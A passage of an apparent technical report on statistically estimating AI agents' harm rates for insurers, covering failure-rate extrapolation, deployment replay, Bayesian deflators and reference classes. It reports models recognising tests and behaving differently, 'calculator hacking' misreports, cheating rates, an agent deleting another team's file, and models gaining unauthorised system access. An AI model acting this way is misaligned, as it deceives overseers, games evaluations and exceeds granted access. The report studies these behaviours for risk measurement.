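**Estimate.** The researchers then generate 1,024 new runs at the chosen setting, α*, and judge each one. In the example, 124 fail, a rate of 12.1%. To calculate back, they also need the slope, s, at which the logarithm of the failure rate rises with α. The failure rate P(α) is the sum of the probabilities of all failing outputs y, so its slope is

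d log P/dα = Σ [p_α(y)/P(α)] × d log p_α(y)/dα

The bracket is the probability of output y among failures. The slope is therefore the average, over the failures, of how fast each one's log-probability changes, and the token probabilities already supply that number. The estimate for any other setting β is

P(β) = P(α*) × e^(s(β − α*))

With an illustrative slope of 1.6, the rate for the safety-trained model would be 0.121 × e^(−1.6 × 5.5), or about 1.8 in 100,000. The effect of an error in the slope grows with the distance. Here, if the true slope were 10% steeper, the rate would be lower by a factor of 2.4.

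Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 such estimates with direct counts from much larger samples, and 37 were within a factor of three. The typical error was a factor of about 1.4. Each batch needed 1,024 judged runs, plus up to about 2,900 unjudged ones for the short tasks. Measuring the rarest failures directly can take hundreds of thousands of runs. All 41 failures appeared at least five times in the direct counts, so the accuracy for rarer ones is unknown.

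The calculation assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate follows a straight line back to the target model. As a check, the researchers also estimate the rate by weighting each failure by its probability under the target model divided by its probability under the amplified one. This method doesn't need the straight-line assumption, but it misses kinds of failure that the amplified model rarely produces. On one programming task, its estimate was about 77 times too low, while the straight-line estimate was 31% too high.

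An outside insurer could rarely use this method on a commercial model, because it requires the token probabilities of both versions. The evidence is also limited to one small model writing short pieces of code in response to fixed prompts, while an agent's overall failure rate depends on the whole range of requests it receives.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's method, described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), takes real conversations with the current model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. An automated grader then counts the bad replies. OpenAI reports in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) that it has started using the method alongside its other checks before a release.

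Williams and colleagues tested the simulation method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases. For GPT-5.4, they committed to predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at how often each occurred in real use. Among the kinds whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the simulations predicted the direction of change 84% of the time.

The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated software environment and the real one, while changes in what users asked mattered less. Without the errors caused by the environment, the worst prediction for GPT-5.4 would have been wrong by a factor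 of about 2.5.

Replay covers a much wider range of requests than Amplify, Locate, Estimate, but it can only count failures that occur in the sample. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million.

### From a test rate to a harm rate

Both methods estimate how often a model produces a certain kind of output. That estimate is a harm rate only if the test inputs match real use, the output leads to harm, and the model behaves the same way in testing as in real use.

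A precise estimator can't correct for wrong inputs. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often users trick a chatbot into breaking its safety rules. It works in stages, each time keeping roughly the tenth of inputs closest to a violation, then multiplies the probabilities from all the stages. The average error was 2.6%, although the reference figures used to measure it were themselves uncertain by about 28%. But the analyst has to supply the share of users who are attackers. If that share is one in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000, the rate of successful attacks is about ten times as high, and the simulation can't determine which share is right.

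Using old inputs makes the estimates only somewhat less accurate. When Williams and colleagues replayed public conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead of recent private ones, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. An outside auditor could therefore use public conversations to get a rough estimate for a chatbot. Replaying an agent's work is harder because the simulation also has to reproduce the files, databases and websites that the agent acts on.

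Testers can also miss some kinds of failure entirely. A classic estimate of the chance that the next run will show a new kind, due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of runs. If 10,000 runs reveal five kinds of failure once each, that chance is about 5 in 10,000. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) turns this estimate into an upper limit that stays valid however often the developer checks it during testing, and extends it to test tasks that differ from real use in a known way. The limit applies only to how often new failures will occur, and a rare one could still be very harmful.

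Whether a failed test indicates harm depends on what the test counts as a failure. In one programming task used by Reichherzer and colleagues, a program had to reject a malicious file. They ran two safety-trained versions of a model 150,000 times in total and counted 13 security failures. All 13 programs used the safe way of reading files and failed because they mishandled an error message, so none of the failures demonstrated a security hole.

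The same action can also be harmless for one customer and ruinous for another. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) therefore price each task from the customer's exposed assets and the agent's recorded actions. In a simulated portfolio, their average pricing error was $569, compared with $17,700 when everyone was charged the same. But there were no claim histories to check the prices against, so the researchers generated the losses from their own rules, and the $569 measures how closely the prices match those generated losses.

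Insurers would need evidence for every step from test score to claims. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* reports no public demonstration that any test result predicts how often losses occur. In *Anthropic's Fourth Way*, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re likewise expects that testing methods will have to change before insurers can rely on them. OpenAI's comparison does not supply the missing evidence, because it checks simulated bad replies against real ones without following either to a loss.

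Finally, a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues gave transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to separate copies of the model and asked whether each came from a test. The copies labelled at least 98.9% of conventional test transcripts as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. GPT-5.2 also mentioned being tested in its reasoning in 1.2% of samples from one group of alignment tests and 26.8% of samples from another, compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

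Replayed conversations reduce this bias considerably. On each of these measures, the rate for replays was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real conversations, so GPT-5.2 could have recognised at most about 14% of replays as tests. If it never misbehaved in those replays, and failures were otherwise spread evenly, the measured failure rate would be about 14% too low. A conventional test that the model almost always recognises could miss nearly every failure.

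### Test results as the reference rate

Testing can supply the reference rate, and incident records can be used to estimate the deflator, which is then the ratio of the real harm rate to the test-based rate. Suppose the hypothetical agent fails 50 times per million simulated tasks, and an audit suggests that one failure in ten would cause a recorded harm. The reference rate is then 5 per million, so the expected count over 2 million tasks is 10. With 3 incidents and the Gamma(4, 4) prior, the estimated deflator is 7/14, or 0.5, which gives an estimated harm rate of 2.5 per million.

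Skipping the audit would inflate the estimate. With a reference rate of 50 per million, the expected count is 100 and the estimated harm rate is 3.4 per million, more than twice the raw rate of 1.5. The estimate is this high even though the agent's own record has a credibility weight of 96%, because the prior is based on the false assumption that nearly every failed test corresponds to an incident.

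The developer also has to choose c, which sets how closely the prior expects real rates to follow test rates. The results for GPT-5.4 give a first indication of its value. Dividing each real rate by its simulated rate gives 20 deflators, of which 12 are above 1 and 7 below. Their logarithms have a standard deviation of 0.80, which corresponds to a c of about 2. Without calculator hacking, the standard deviation is 0.51 and c is about 4. Part of this spread is due to chance, since the rarest kinds of misbehaviour probably appeared only two or three times in the simulation.

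The previous model's record is a reference class that takes less work to use than simulation. Using GPT-5.2's real rates to predict GPT-5.4's gives a standard deviation of 0.77, or 0.75 without calculator hacking. Simulation was therefore more accurate only without its worst error. In the planned statistical comparison, which included that error, simulation did not predict better than assuming that rates had not changed. Williams and colleagues suspect that such errors came mainly from a difference in how they generated replies. They have since corrected it, so later simulations may be more accurate.

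A deflator estimated for one release would be more useful if it also applied to the next. The table shows the deflators for four of the nine kinds of misbehaviour that have published rates for three releases.

| Real rate divided by simulated rate | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Hate | 1.9 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 1.4 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
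| Unsafe advice on self-harm | 0.9 | 3.8 | 0.7 |
| Geometric average of all nine | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |

The deflator for harassment was stable, but most of the others changed between releases. Multiplying each simulated rate by the same category's deflator from the previous release would have made 14 of the 18 later predictions worse. The average across categories hardly changed, so a developer in this position should start each category from the common average of about 1.3 and adjust it using the new release's own record.

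These figures come from chat replies, where a grader can find hundreds of bad examples in a sample. For an agent's most serious harms, a developer would have few or no real incidents to compare with the test rates. The developer would have to estimate c from more frequent, less serious failures, assuming that tests predict both kinds equally well.

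## How much a handful of incidents can tell the model

The full model has to estimate a deflator curve, a length-scale and an overdispersion parameter, perhaps from only three or five incidents. Fisher information measures how much a count can contribute to such estimates. It is larger when a small change in the unknown quantity would change the probabilities of the possible counts more.

### Measuring information in incidents

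If the expected count is E and the log-deflator is θ, the mean count is μ = E e^θ. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of the Poisson probability of n incidents is

nθ − E e^θ

Fisher information is the negative of this expression's average curvature. The first term is linear in θ, so it has no curvature. The second contributes E e^θ, which is μ. A cell with a mean count of μ therefore carries μ units of information about the log-deflator, or one unit per expected incident. *Bayesian leveraging of historical control data for a clinical trial* (Roychoudhury and Neuenschwander, 2019) uses the same unit for events such as deaths.

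A normal prior with standard deviation s carries information 1/s², so a standard deviation of 0.5 counts as four incidents and a standard deviation of 1 as one. *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes* (Neuenschwander, Weber and colleagues, 2019) defines a prior's worth similarly, as the average ratio of its information to that of one observation. By this definition, the Gamma(4, 4) prior is worth 4 expected incidents, while two other definitions the paper reviews give 3 and 4.5. The definitions disagree much more for priors with heavy tails. In one example, the same prior is worth 33, 67 or 133 observations.

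The hypothetical agent had 3 incidents, while its class's rate implied 8. If its true deflator is 1, its record carries as much information as 8 incidents, twice as much as a prior worth 4. If its true deflator equals its raw ratio of 0.375, the record is worth only 3 incidents, less than the prior. *Quantifying Observed Prior Impact* (2020) argues for measuring a prior's influence against the observed data, because analysts usually want to know how much the prior affected the analysis they are reporting.

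The most probable log-deflator combines the two sources. It solves

n − E e^θ − (θ − m)/s² = 0

where m is the prior mean. With m = 0 and s = 0.5, the solution is θ = −0.48, which gives a deflator of 0.62 and a rate of about 2.5 per million. The record has moved θ about half of the way from 0 to −0.98, the logarithm of the raw ratio. Before the data, the 95% interval for the rate was 1.5 to 10.7 per million, and afterwards it is roughly 1.3 to 4.8. Three incidents are therefore enough to make rates far above the class's unlikely, although they barely change the lower limit.

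### Dividing the record into cells

Suppose the developer wants to know whether the deflator changes with task length, and divides the agent's tasks into five bands from shortest to longest. Most tasks are short, so the 8 expected incidents split into 4, 2, 1, 0.6 and 0.4. If each band has its own deflator and a prior worth four incidents, the weight on the data from a band with μ expected incidents is μ/(μ + 4). This weight is also the share of the prior variance that the data remove, so the developer can use it to compare separate deflators with smoothed ones.

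| Expected incidents in the band | Separate deflators | Gaussian process, length-scale of two bands | One shared deflator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 58% | 67% |
| 2 | 33% | 59% | 67% |
| 1 | 20% | 48% | 67% |
| 0.6 | 13% | 35% | 67% |
| 0.4 | 9% | 23% | 67% |

These shares assume that the agent's true deflator is 1. If it is lower, they are all smaller.

With separate deflators, the prior supplies at least half of every estimate and 91% of the estimate for the longest tasks. If the longest tasks have no incidents, their estimated deflator under the Gamma(4, 4) prior is 0.91. If they have one incident, their raw ratio is 2.5, but the estimate rises only to 1.14. The prior therefore determines almost all of the curve's shape. The record alone could reliably show a difference between the first and last bands only if their deflators differed by a factor of roughly 25, so it would not reveal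 a 1.65-fold difference like that in the larger pension fund.

### What the length-scale needs

A Gaussian process raises the shares in the table by letting each band borrow from its neighbours. At a length-scale of two bands, the correlation between neighbouring log-deflators is 0.88, and the share for the longest tasks rises from 9% to 23% without any new incidents. The increase comes from assuming that long tasks have much the same deflator as slightly shorter ones, and the length-scale sets the strength of that assumption. The developer has to choose the length-scale, because even the pension fund's data on deaths barely narrowed it down.

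The assumption is reasonable for task length because the bands, like ages, have a meaningful order. A one-hour task is closer to a 40-minute task than to a ten-second one. Types of task have no such order. If the five cells were coding, customer service, research, scheduling and travel booking, the developer could list them in any order, and the kernel would still treat neighbours on the list as similar.

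Moving the smallest cell from the end of the list to second place, next to the largest, raises its share from 23% to 56%, even though neither the agent's behavior nor the developer's knowledge of the tasks has changed.

A better model for types of task has one common deflator and a separate adjustment for each type, with the adjustments all drawn from the same normal distribution. It doesn't depend on the order of the list. The model needs a standard deviation for the adjustments, which the developer has to take from other agents because there are so few incidents.

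### Sensitivity to the prior

If the developer lowers the prior mean m by 0.5, the left-hand side of the equation for θ falls by 0.5/s². When s = 0.5, this is a drop of 2, the same as deleting two incidents from the record. With three incidents, a prior mean of −0.5, the value in the pension study, therefore gives a most probable rate of 1.9 per million, the same as a prior mean of 0 would give with one incident. With three incidents, a prior mean of 0 gives 2.5 per million.

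The table gives the most probable rate per million tasks for other choices, always with 3 incidents against 8 expected.

| Prior mean of the log-deflator | Prior worth 1 incident | Prior worth 4 | Prior worth 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (a typical rate of 2.4) | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| 0 (a typical rate of 4.0) | 1.9 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 (a typical rate of 6.6) | 2.1 | 3.0 | 4.5 |

A developer could defend several of these priors, and the highest estimate is more than twice the lowest. Moving the prior mean from −0.5 to −0.2, which hardly changed the pension study's results, raises the agent's estimated harm rate by 16%. An operator who would withdraw the agent at 4 per million should know that one of these nine priors leads to that decision.

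Estimating the prior's standard deviation from the data does not solve the problem. Roychoudhury and Neuenschwander give the spread between trials its own prior, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 1.12. If the spread were known to be 0.02, the resulting prior for a new trial would carry as much weight as 2,500 events. At 1.12, it would carry less weight than one event. They could narrow this range using several earlier trials, which the developer of a single agent does not have.

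Roychoudhury and Neuenschwander's ovarian cancer example also shows how a prior with too much weight can pull an estimate away from the data. Nine earlier studies, with median survival between 1 and 2.9 years, gave a prior with as much information as 58 deaths. The tenth study had an observed median of 2.7 years, but full borrowing lowered the estimate to 2.0. When they gave equal weight to the possibility that the tenth study was unlike the others, the estimate was 2.6.

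Very vague priors on the spread also cause problems. *Bayesian inference for Poisson-gamma models* (2006), a blog post about road-crash models, calls one popular choice, Gamma(0.01, 0.01), "nothing but trouble", and a commenter adds that such priors are less neutral than they look. *Bayesian Models for the detection…*, a Portuguese study of road accidents, cites a 2008 finding by Lord and Miranda-Moreno that vague priors of this kind can give inaccurate estimates when counts are low and samples small, as they are for a developer with three incidents.

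### Why one total cannot reveal overdispersion

If an agent has 3 incidents where 8 were expected, its harm rate may be low, or its rate may be ordinary and its counts highly variable. A single total cannot distinguish between these explanations, because measuring variation requires repeated counts.

The probability of exactly three incidents, averaged over a normal prior on θ with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, is 6.0% if ω = 0, 6.8% if ω = 1 and 7.1% if ω = 2. These figures are so close that the record has almost no influence on the estimate of ω. Under the pension study's prior, the data move the mean of ω only from 0.80 to about 0.82. The study's fitted value, about 0.2, describes deaths and is no guide to software failures.

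The dates of the incidents add a little information. If three incidents fall at random over twelve equally busy months, at least two share a month 24% of the time, so two incidents in March would not be unusual. All three share a month only 0.7% of the time. A developer could therefore detect only extreme clustering.

Demographers can estimate overdispersion because they have many counts. *Bayesian mortality forecasting with a Conway–Maxwell–Poisson specification* (Wong and Valdez, 2026) uses 4,200 counts of deaths among men in England and Wales, covering 100 ages over 42 years. If a Poisson model were correct, it would fit about 5% of these counts poorly, but a standard version fitted 27% poorly. Adding an effect for year of birth reduced this to 11%, so much of what had looked like random variation was a difference between generations that the first model left out. The same problem is likely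 when an AI developer estimates ω from other agents' records, because a large value may only mean that the model lacks an important variable, such as the software version.

With few counts, estimates of overdispersion also tend to be too low. Lloyd-Smith (2007), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of the Negative Binomial Dispersion Parameter*, simulated data sets of 10 to 300 counts with variance μ + μ²/k, where a smaller k means more overdispersion. In small samples, the estimates of k were generally too high. Leaving out some of the zero counts made this bias worse, and larger samples did not correct it. A developer who keeps records only for months with incidents would make this mistake. If every count is zero, the data provide no estimate of k.

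Road engineers avoid the problem by never estimating overdispersion from a single site. As *Beyond Empirical Bayes* explains, Hauer's method uses one value for each type of road, fixed before anyone looks at the site. A developer with few incidents can likewise take ω from the reference class.

### Incidents that share a cause

One flaw in an agent can cause several incidents before anyone fixes it. Suppose the number of harmful flaws, N, has a Poisson distribution with mean ν, and each flaw causes S incidents, where S varies independently from flaw to flaw. We can derive the variance of the total number of incidents in three steps.

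1. The mean total is ν E[S], the mean number of flaws times the mean number of incidents per flaw.
2. The total varies because S varies, which contributes ν Var(S), and because N varies, which contributes ν E[S]². Together these make ν E[S²].
3. Dividing the variance by the mean gives E[S²]/E[S], which is 1 + ω in the pension model's notation.

If every flaw causes exactly three incidents, the ratio is 9/3, so ω = 2. Occasional large clusters raise the ratio much more. If nine flaws in ten cause one incident each and the tenth causes ten, the average is only 1.9 incidents per flaw, but the variance of the incident count is 5.7 times its mean.

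Dividing the information by 1 + ω accounts for the clustering. With ω = 2, three incidents carry as much information as one independent event. Counting flaws instead of incidents gives the same answer. The 8 incidents implied by the class's rate become 2.67 flaws, and the agent has had one. Under the Gamma(4, 4) prior, the estimated deflator is (4 + 1)/(4 + 2.67), or 0.75, and the estimated rate rises from 2.3 to 3.0 per million.

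This calculation requires the developer to group the class's incidents by flaw as well, which is hard when a database entry may cover many harms. Grouping the agent's own incidents is easier. Three incidents are too few to infer ω with a model, but an engineer can investigate all three and find out whether they share a cause.

### Choosing a form for the variance

The pension model's variance is μ(1 + ω), which suits incidents that arrive in clusters. The common alternative is μ + μ²/k, which the gamma-Poisson model produces with k in place of c. Cruz Reyes and Ardila Bolívar (2026), in *Bayesian Node–Edge Modeling of Road Crashes in Central Bogotá*, apply this alternative to road crashes, giving each location its own random factor. For an AI agent, it suits cases where something changes the rate for a whole cell, such as a month in which users gave the agent unusually risky work.

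*Quasi-Poisson vs. Negative Binomial Regression* (Ver Hoef and Boveng, 2007) compares the weight that each form gives to a cell when fitting a model. A cell with expected count μ gets weight μ/(1 + ω) under the quasi-Poisson form and μ/(1 + μ/k) under the negative binomial. Each weight is the cell's information about the log-deflator after allowing for the extra variance. The table uses ω = 1 and k = 8, which make the two variances equal at an expected count of 8.

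| Expected count | Information with variance μ(1 + ω) | Information with variance μ + μ²/k |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.7 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 80 | 40 | 7.3 |
| 800 | 400 | 7.9 |

Under the second form, a cell's information never exceeds k, however much the agent is used.

Ver Hoef and Boveng found a case where the choice of form changed the estimate. They fitted both forms to counts of harbour seals at 423 sites in Alaska to estimate how much the date affected the number of seals ashore. The first form put the count on 18 August at 1.17 times the count on the average survey date, and the second put it at 2.45 times. The second form gave relatively more weight to sites with fewer than 32 seals. The first fitted the larger counts much better. Ver Hoef and Boveng saw no great difference between the two forms for most of their other surveys.

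The choice therefore matters when some cells are much larger than others and the effect being estimated differs between them, but it hardly matters with a single total of three incidents. The second form's random factor would multiply the same count as the deflator, so we could not estimate the two separately, and adding the factor would have the same effect as widening the prior.

The choice between the two forms can matter when the developer divides a small record into cells. Under the first form with ω = 1, the 8 expected incidents carry information 4 whether or not they are divided. Under the second with k = 8, they carry 4 as a single total but 6.1 when split into the five bands, because this form gives each band an independent random factor. Dividing the record more finely would make the estimate look more certain without any new evidence. The first form is safer for an agent with few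 incidents, unless the developer has a good reason to think that conditions vary independently between cells.

### What to keep at 3, 30 and 300 incidents

The next table measures information by the number of incidents recorded and assumes a prior worth four incidents. The incidents are spread over the five bands in the same proportions as before. The table's last column gives the smallest ratio between two deflators that would be statistically significant at the 95% level if each half of the tasks had half the incidents. All the figures assume Poisson counts. With ω = 1, a developer would need twice as many incidents to get the same figures.

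| Incidents | Weight on own record, single deflator | Weight in the largest band | Weight in the smallest band | Detectable ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 43% | 27% | 4% | 10 |
| 30 | 88% | 79% | 27% | 2 |
| 300 | 99% | 97% | 79% | 1.25 |

The advice here on how much of the model to keep is a judgement based on these figures and has not been tested. At 3 incidents, the developer should keep the table of reference rates, one constant deflator and an explicit prior, and drop the Gaussian process. The value of ω should come from the reference class or from an investigation of the incidents. Neither source is precise, so the developer should report the estimated rate at several values of ω. With the Gamma(4, 4) prior and the credibility weights for overdispersed counts, the estimate is 2.3 per million at ω = 0, 2.8 at ω = 1 and 3.0 at ω = 2. The developer should also vary the prior mean.

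By 30 incidents, the agent's own record mostly determines a constant deflator, so the choice of prior matters much less. The developer could give two or three broad groups of tasks different deflators, if she chooses the groups before looking at the incidents and shrinks the deflators towards a common value. She might be able to detect a twofold difference between groups. A smooth curve would still depend mainly on its length-scale, which she would have to fix using other agents' records.

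At around 300 incidents, a Gaussian process becomes worth trying if the deflator plausibly changes with an ordered variable such as time or task length. Its length-scale would remain uncertain, and the developer should keep the fitted curve only if it predicts new incidents better than a constant deflator. The developer can also begin to estimate ω. With 30 monthly counts averaging ten incidents each, the standard error of 1 + ω is about 26% under a Poisson model, so the developer would probably detect an ω of 1 but would not detect an ω of 0.2.

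## When the system does not resemble its reference class

The hypothetical agent's reference rate, 4 incidents per million tasks, is the rate of other agents doing similar work. But the agent also belongs to other classes with different rates, such as all AI systems, its developer's products and perhaps agents that can make payments. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among such classes the reference class problem. In *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), Alan Hájek argued that it affects every theory of probability that offers useful guidance, not only the view that probabilities are frequencies. He answers that a probability is always conditional on some description of the case, but he concedes that this does not settle which description people should act on.

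### One agent, several classes

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have had internet access, a rate of 21 per million. A later search of about 481 million transcripts, many of them unrelated to security, found four, or 0.008 per million. The second rate is over 2,500 times lower, mainly because its reference class is much broader.

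The rate is far higher in a third class. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), one model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The rate for all 481 million transcripts may be accurate, but an insurer that relied on it to cover tests like this one would badly underestimate the risk.

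The next table shows how the choice of class changes the hypothetical agent's estimate. The agent has 3 incidents in 2 million tasks, and the prior on the deflator is Gamma(4, 4). All the class rates are invented. The last column gives the probability, under the prior, of a count at least as far from the expected count as the observed 3, in the same direction.

| Class | Class rate per million | Expected count | Estimated rate per million | Probability of such a record |
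|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI systems, including chatbots | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.2% |
| The developer's earlier agents | 1 | 2 | 1.2 | 32% |
| Agents doing similar work | 4 | 8 | 2.3 | 17% |
| Agents that can make payments | 8 | 16 | 2.8 | 3% |
| Agents in their first month of use | 20 | 40 | 3.2 | 0.2% |

Choosing a class that is too safe distorts the estimate more than choosing one that is too dangerous. The prior adds four incidents to the agent's record, plus the number of tasks in which the class would be expected to have four incidents. A dangerous class adds few tasks, but even if it added almost none, the estimate would not exceed 7 incidents in 2 million tasks, or 3.5 per million. The class of all AI systems adds 40 million tasks, which lowers the estimate to a ninth of the agent's raw rate of 1.5 per million.

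A developer who wants a low figure has an incentive to choose a broad, safe class. The agent's own record limits this somewhat, because an average AI system would be very unlikely to have three incidents. But the record is compatible with class rates of 1 and 4 per million and does not clearly exclude 8, so estimates from 1.2 to 2.8 remain possible.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. A narrower class has more similar members, but fewer of them. For example, there might be only two other agents that come from the same developer, do the same kind of work and can make payments, and they might have had only one incident between them. A developer should at least choose the class before looking at the agent's record, and publish estimates for other defensible classes.

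### How much AI systems differ

A reference class can have the right average and still be a poor guide if its members differ too much. Some of the best data on differences between AI agents come from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety and also sells private tests to their developers. In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* listed each of 20 models' average cheating rate over 25 ordinary tasks. The table gives twelve of these rates, some of them from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Open-weight models are those that anyone can download.

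| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Lowest of four open-weight models | 16.6% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Highest of the Gemini 4 models (Google) | 19.5% |
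| Highest of four open-weight models | 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The logarithms of these rates have a standard deviation of about 1.4. That figure leaves out eight of the 20 models, but their rates all lie between the extremes, so the standard deviation for all 20 is probably slightly lower. The five most widely reported rates (0.8%, 4.1% twice, 50.9% and 62.8%) give 1.9, but they include both extremes. Little of the variation is due to sampling error. If every rate were as uncertain as the one for Opus 5.5, whose 95% interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, sampling error would account for only about a tenth of the variance.

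The running example assumed a standard deviation of 0.5, which gives three incidents a credibility weight of 0.43 on the log scale. The weight rises to 0.85 at a standard deviation of 1.4 and to 0.91 at 1.9. At 1.4, the class counts for only half an incident. The agent's most probable rate is then 1.7 per million, close to its raw rate of 1.5, so the developer would have gained almost nothing by borrowing.

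In such a varied class, even the reference rate is ambiguous. The twelve cheating rates have an average of 20% but a geometric mean of 10%, because a few very high rates pull the average up. If the logarithms of harm rates follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.4, the average is e^(1.4²/2), or 2.7, times the typical rate. A class with an average of 4 incidents per million would then have a typical rate of 1.5, the same as the hypothetical agent's raw rate. The agent's record, which looked good because it had three incidents where 8 were expected, would therefore be ordinary for this class.

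Cheating in a test does not always mean harm in real use. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, which would be an incident outside a test. But an agent that only fools a scoring program may harm nobody. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that models also cheat outside tests, but harm rates could still vary much less than cheating rates, or more.

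How much models vary also depends on the kind of failure. Gray Swan tested how often attackers could get help with chemical or biological weapons from Gemini 4 Neon, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. The standard deviation of the three models' log rates is 1.2 for cheating, 0.7 for chemical weapons and 0.4 for biological weapons. Three models are too few for a firm comparison, but a reference class could well be informative about one harm and nearly useless for another. The models' ranking also changes with the kind of failure. Google's newest models did worse than OpenAI's on cheating, but they were among the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads.

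Narrower classes look more promising. The three known rates for Gemini 4 models have a standard deviation of 0.5, the value used in the running example. The class has to be "Gemini 4 models" rather than "Google models" because Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more than three times as often as any of those three.

### New releases

Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of Gray Swan's runs, and its successor, Opus 5.5, cheated in 4.1%. If harm rates change this abruptly, a deflator that stays constant or changes smoothly does not fit them.

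Suppose a developer released a new version halfway through the hypothetical agent's 2 million tasks, and all three incidents came afterwards. A constant deflator gives both versions an estimated rate of 2.3 per million. The new version had 3 incidents where 4 were expected, so if the developer treats it as a separate member of the class, its estimated rate is (4 + 3)/(4 + 4) × 4, or 3.5 per million. If all three incidents had come before the release, the new version's separate estimate would be 2.0 per million.

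Treating versions separately discards any information in the old record about the new version. A compromise is to let the log-deflator change at each release by a random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation s. Even if the developer knew the old version's rate exactly, the new version's log-deflator would still have a standard deviation of s. The old record therefore provides at most as much information about the new version as 1/s² incidents would, however long the record is.

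OpenAI's figures for chat replies, described in the section on testing, suggest a value of about 0.77 for s, because predicting GPT-5.4's rates of misbehaviour from GPT-5.2's gave errors with that standard deviation on the log scale. At that value, the entire record of the previous version counts as at most 1.7 incidents, and the record of the version before it as at most 0.8. The difference between two agents chosen at random from a class with a standard deviation of 0.5 has a standard deviation of 0.71, which is almost as large, so a predecessor may be no better a guide than any other agent in the class.

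Jang had to choose a similar quantity for Waymo's software versions. A common default prior for the spread of the city and version effects gave intervals spanning several orders of magnitude for new cities, so Jang used a tighter prior with an expected spread of 0.4. With that spread, two versions typically differ by a factor of about 1.8, whereas the two Opus models' cheating rates differ by a factor of 3.4. A prior chosen for self-driving cars may therefore be too narrow for AI agents.

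A release can also reduce one harm and increase another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that, in tests with long conversations, the model did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations. A single release effect for all harms would hide such differences, but a few incidents are not enough to estimate a separate effect for each harm.

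Changing an agent's instructions can have as large an effect as changing its model. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity tasks, with and without instructions not to cheat. The strictest instructions reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% overall, but four models cheated more under some versions of the instructions. A developer should therefore log each change of instructions as a new version of the agent.

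Despite these problems, developers still use earlier models as evidence about current ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) cites experience with the company's previous models as one reason that its current ones are unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment, meaning aims that the company did not intend. It lists as a limitation that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Even a long record without incidents would not reveal such a change in advance.

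### Agents built on the same model

Many agents are the same general-purpose model with different instructions and tools. If that base model has a flaw, all of them may share it, so a class of twelve agents contains less evidence than twelve unrelated systems would. Suppose k agents are divided equally among several base models, with m agents on each, and the log-rates of two agents on the same base have correlation ρ. For estimating the class average, the agents are worth

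k/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent members. With twelve agents, four on each of three base models, and a correlation of 0.8, this is 12/3.4, or about 3.5. The correlation is a guess, but even at 0.5 the class is worth fewer than five members. Jang's minimum of about twelve cities for testing a measure of similarity would therefore mean many more than twelve agents.

Shared base models also make the class look more uniform than it is. If the agents' log-rates have a standard deviation of 1.4 overall and ρ is 0.8, the standard deviation among agents on a single base is only 1.4 × √0.2, or 0.63. A developer who estimated the spread from those agents would give three incidents a weight of 0.54 instead of 0.85. The lower weight is reasonable for another agent on the same base, but it would keep the estimate for an agent on a different base much too close to the class average.

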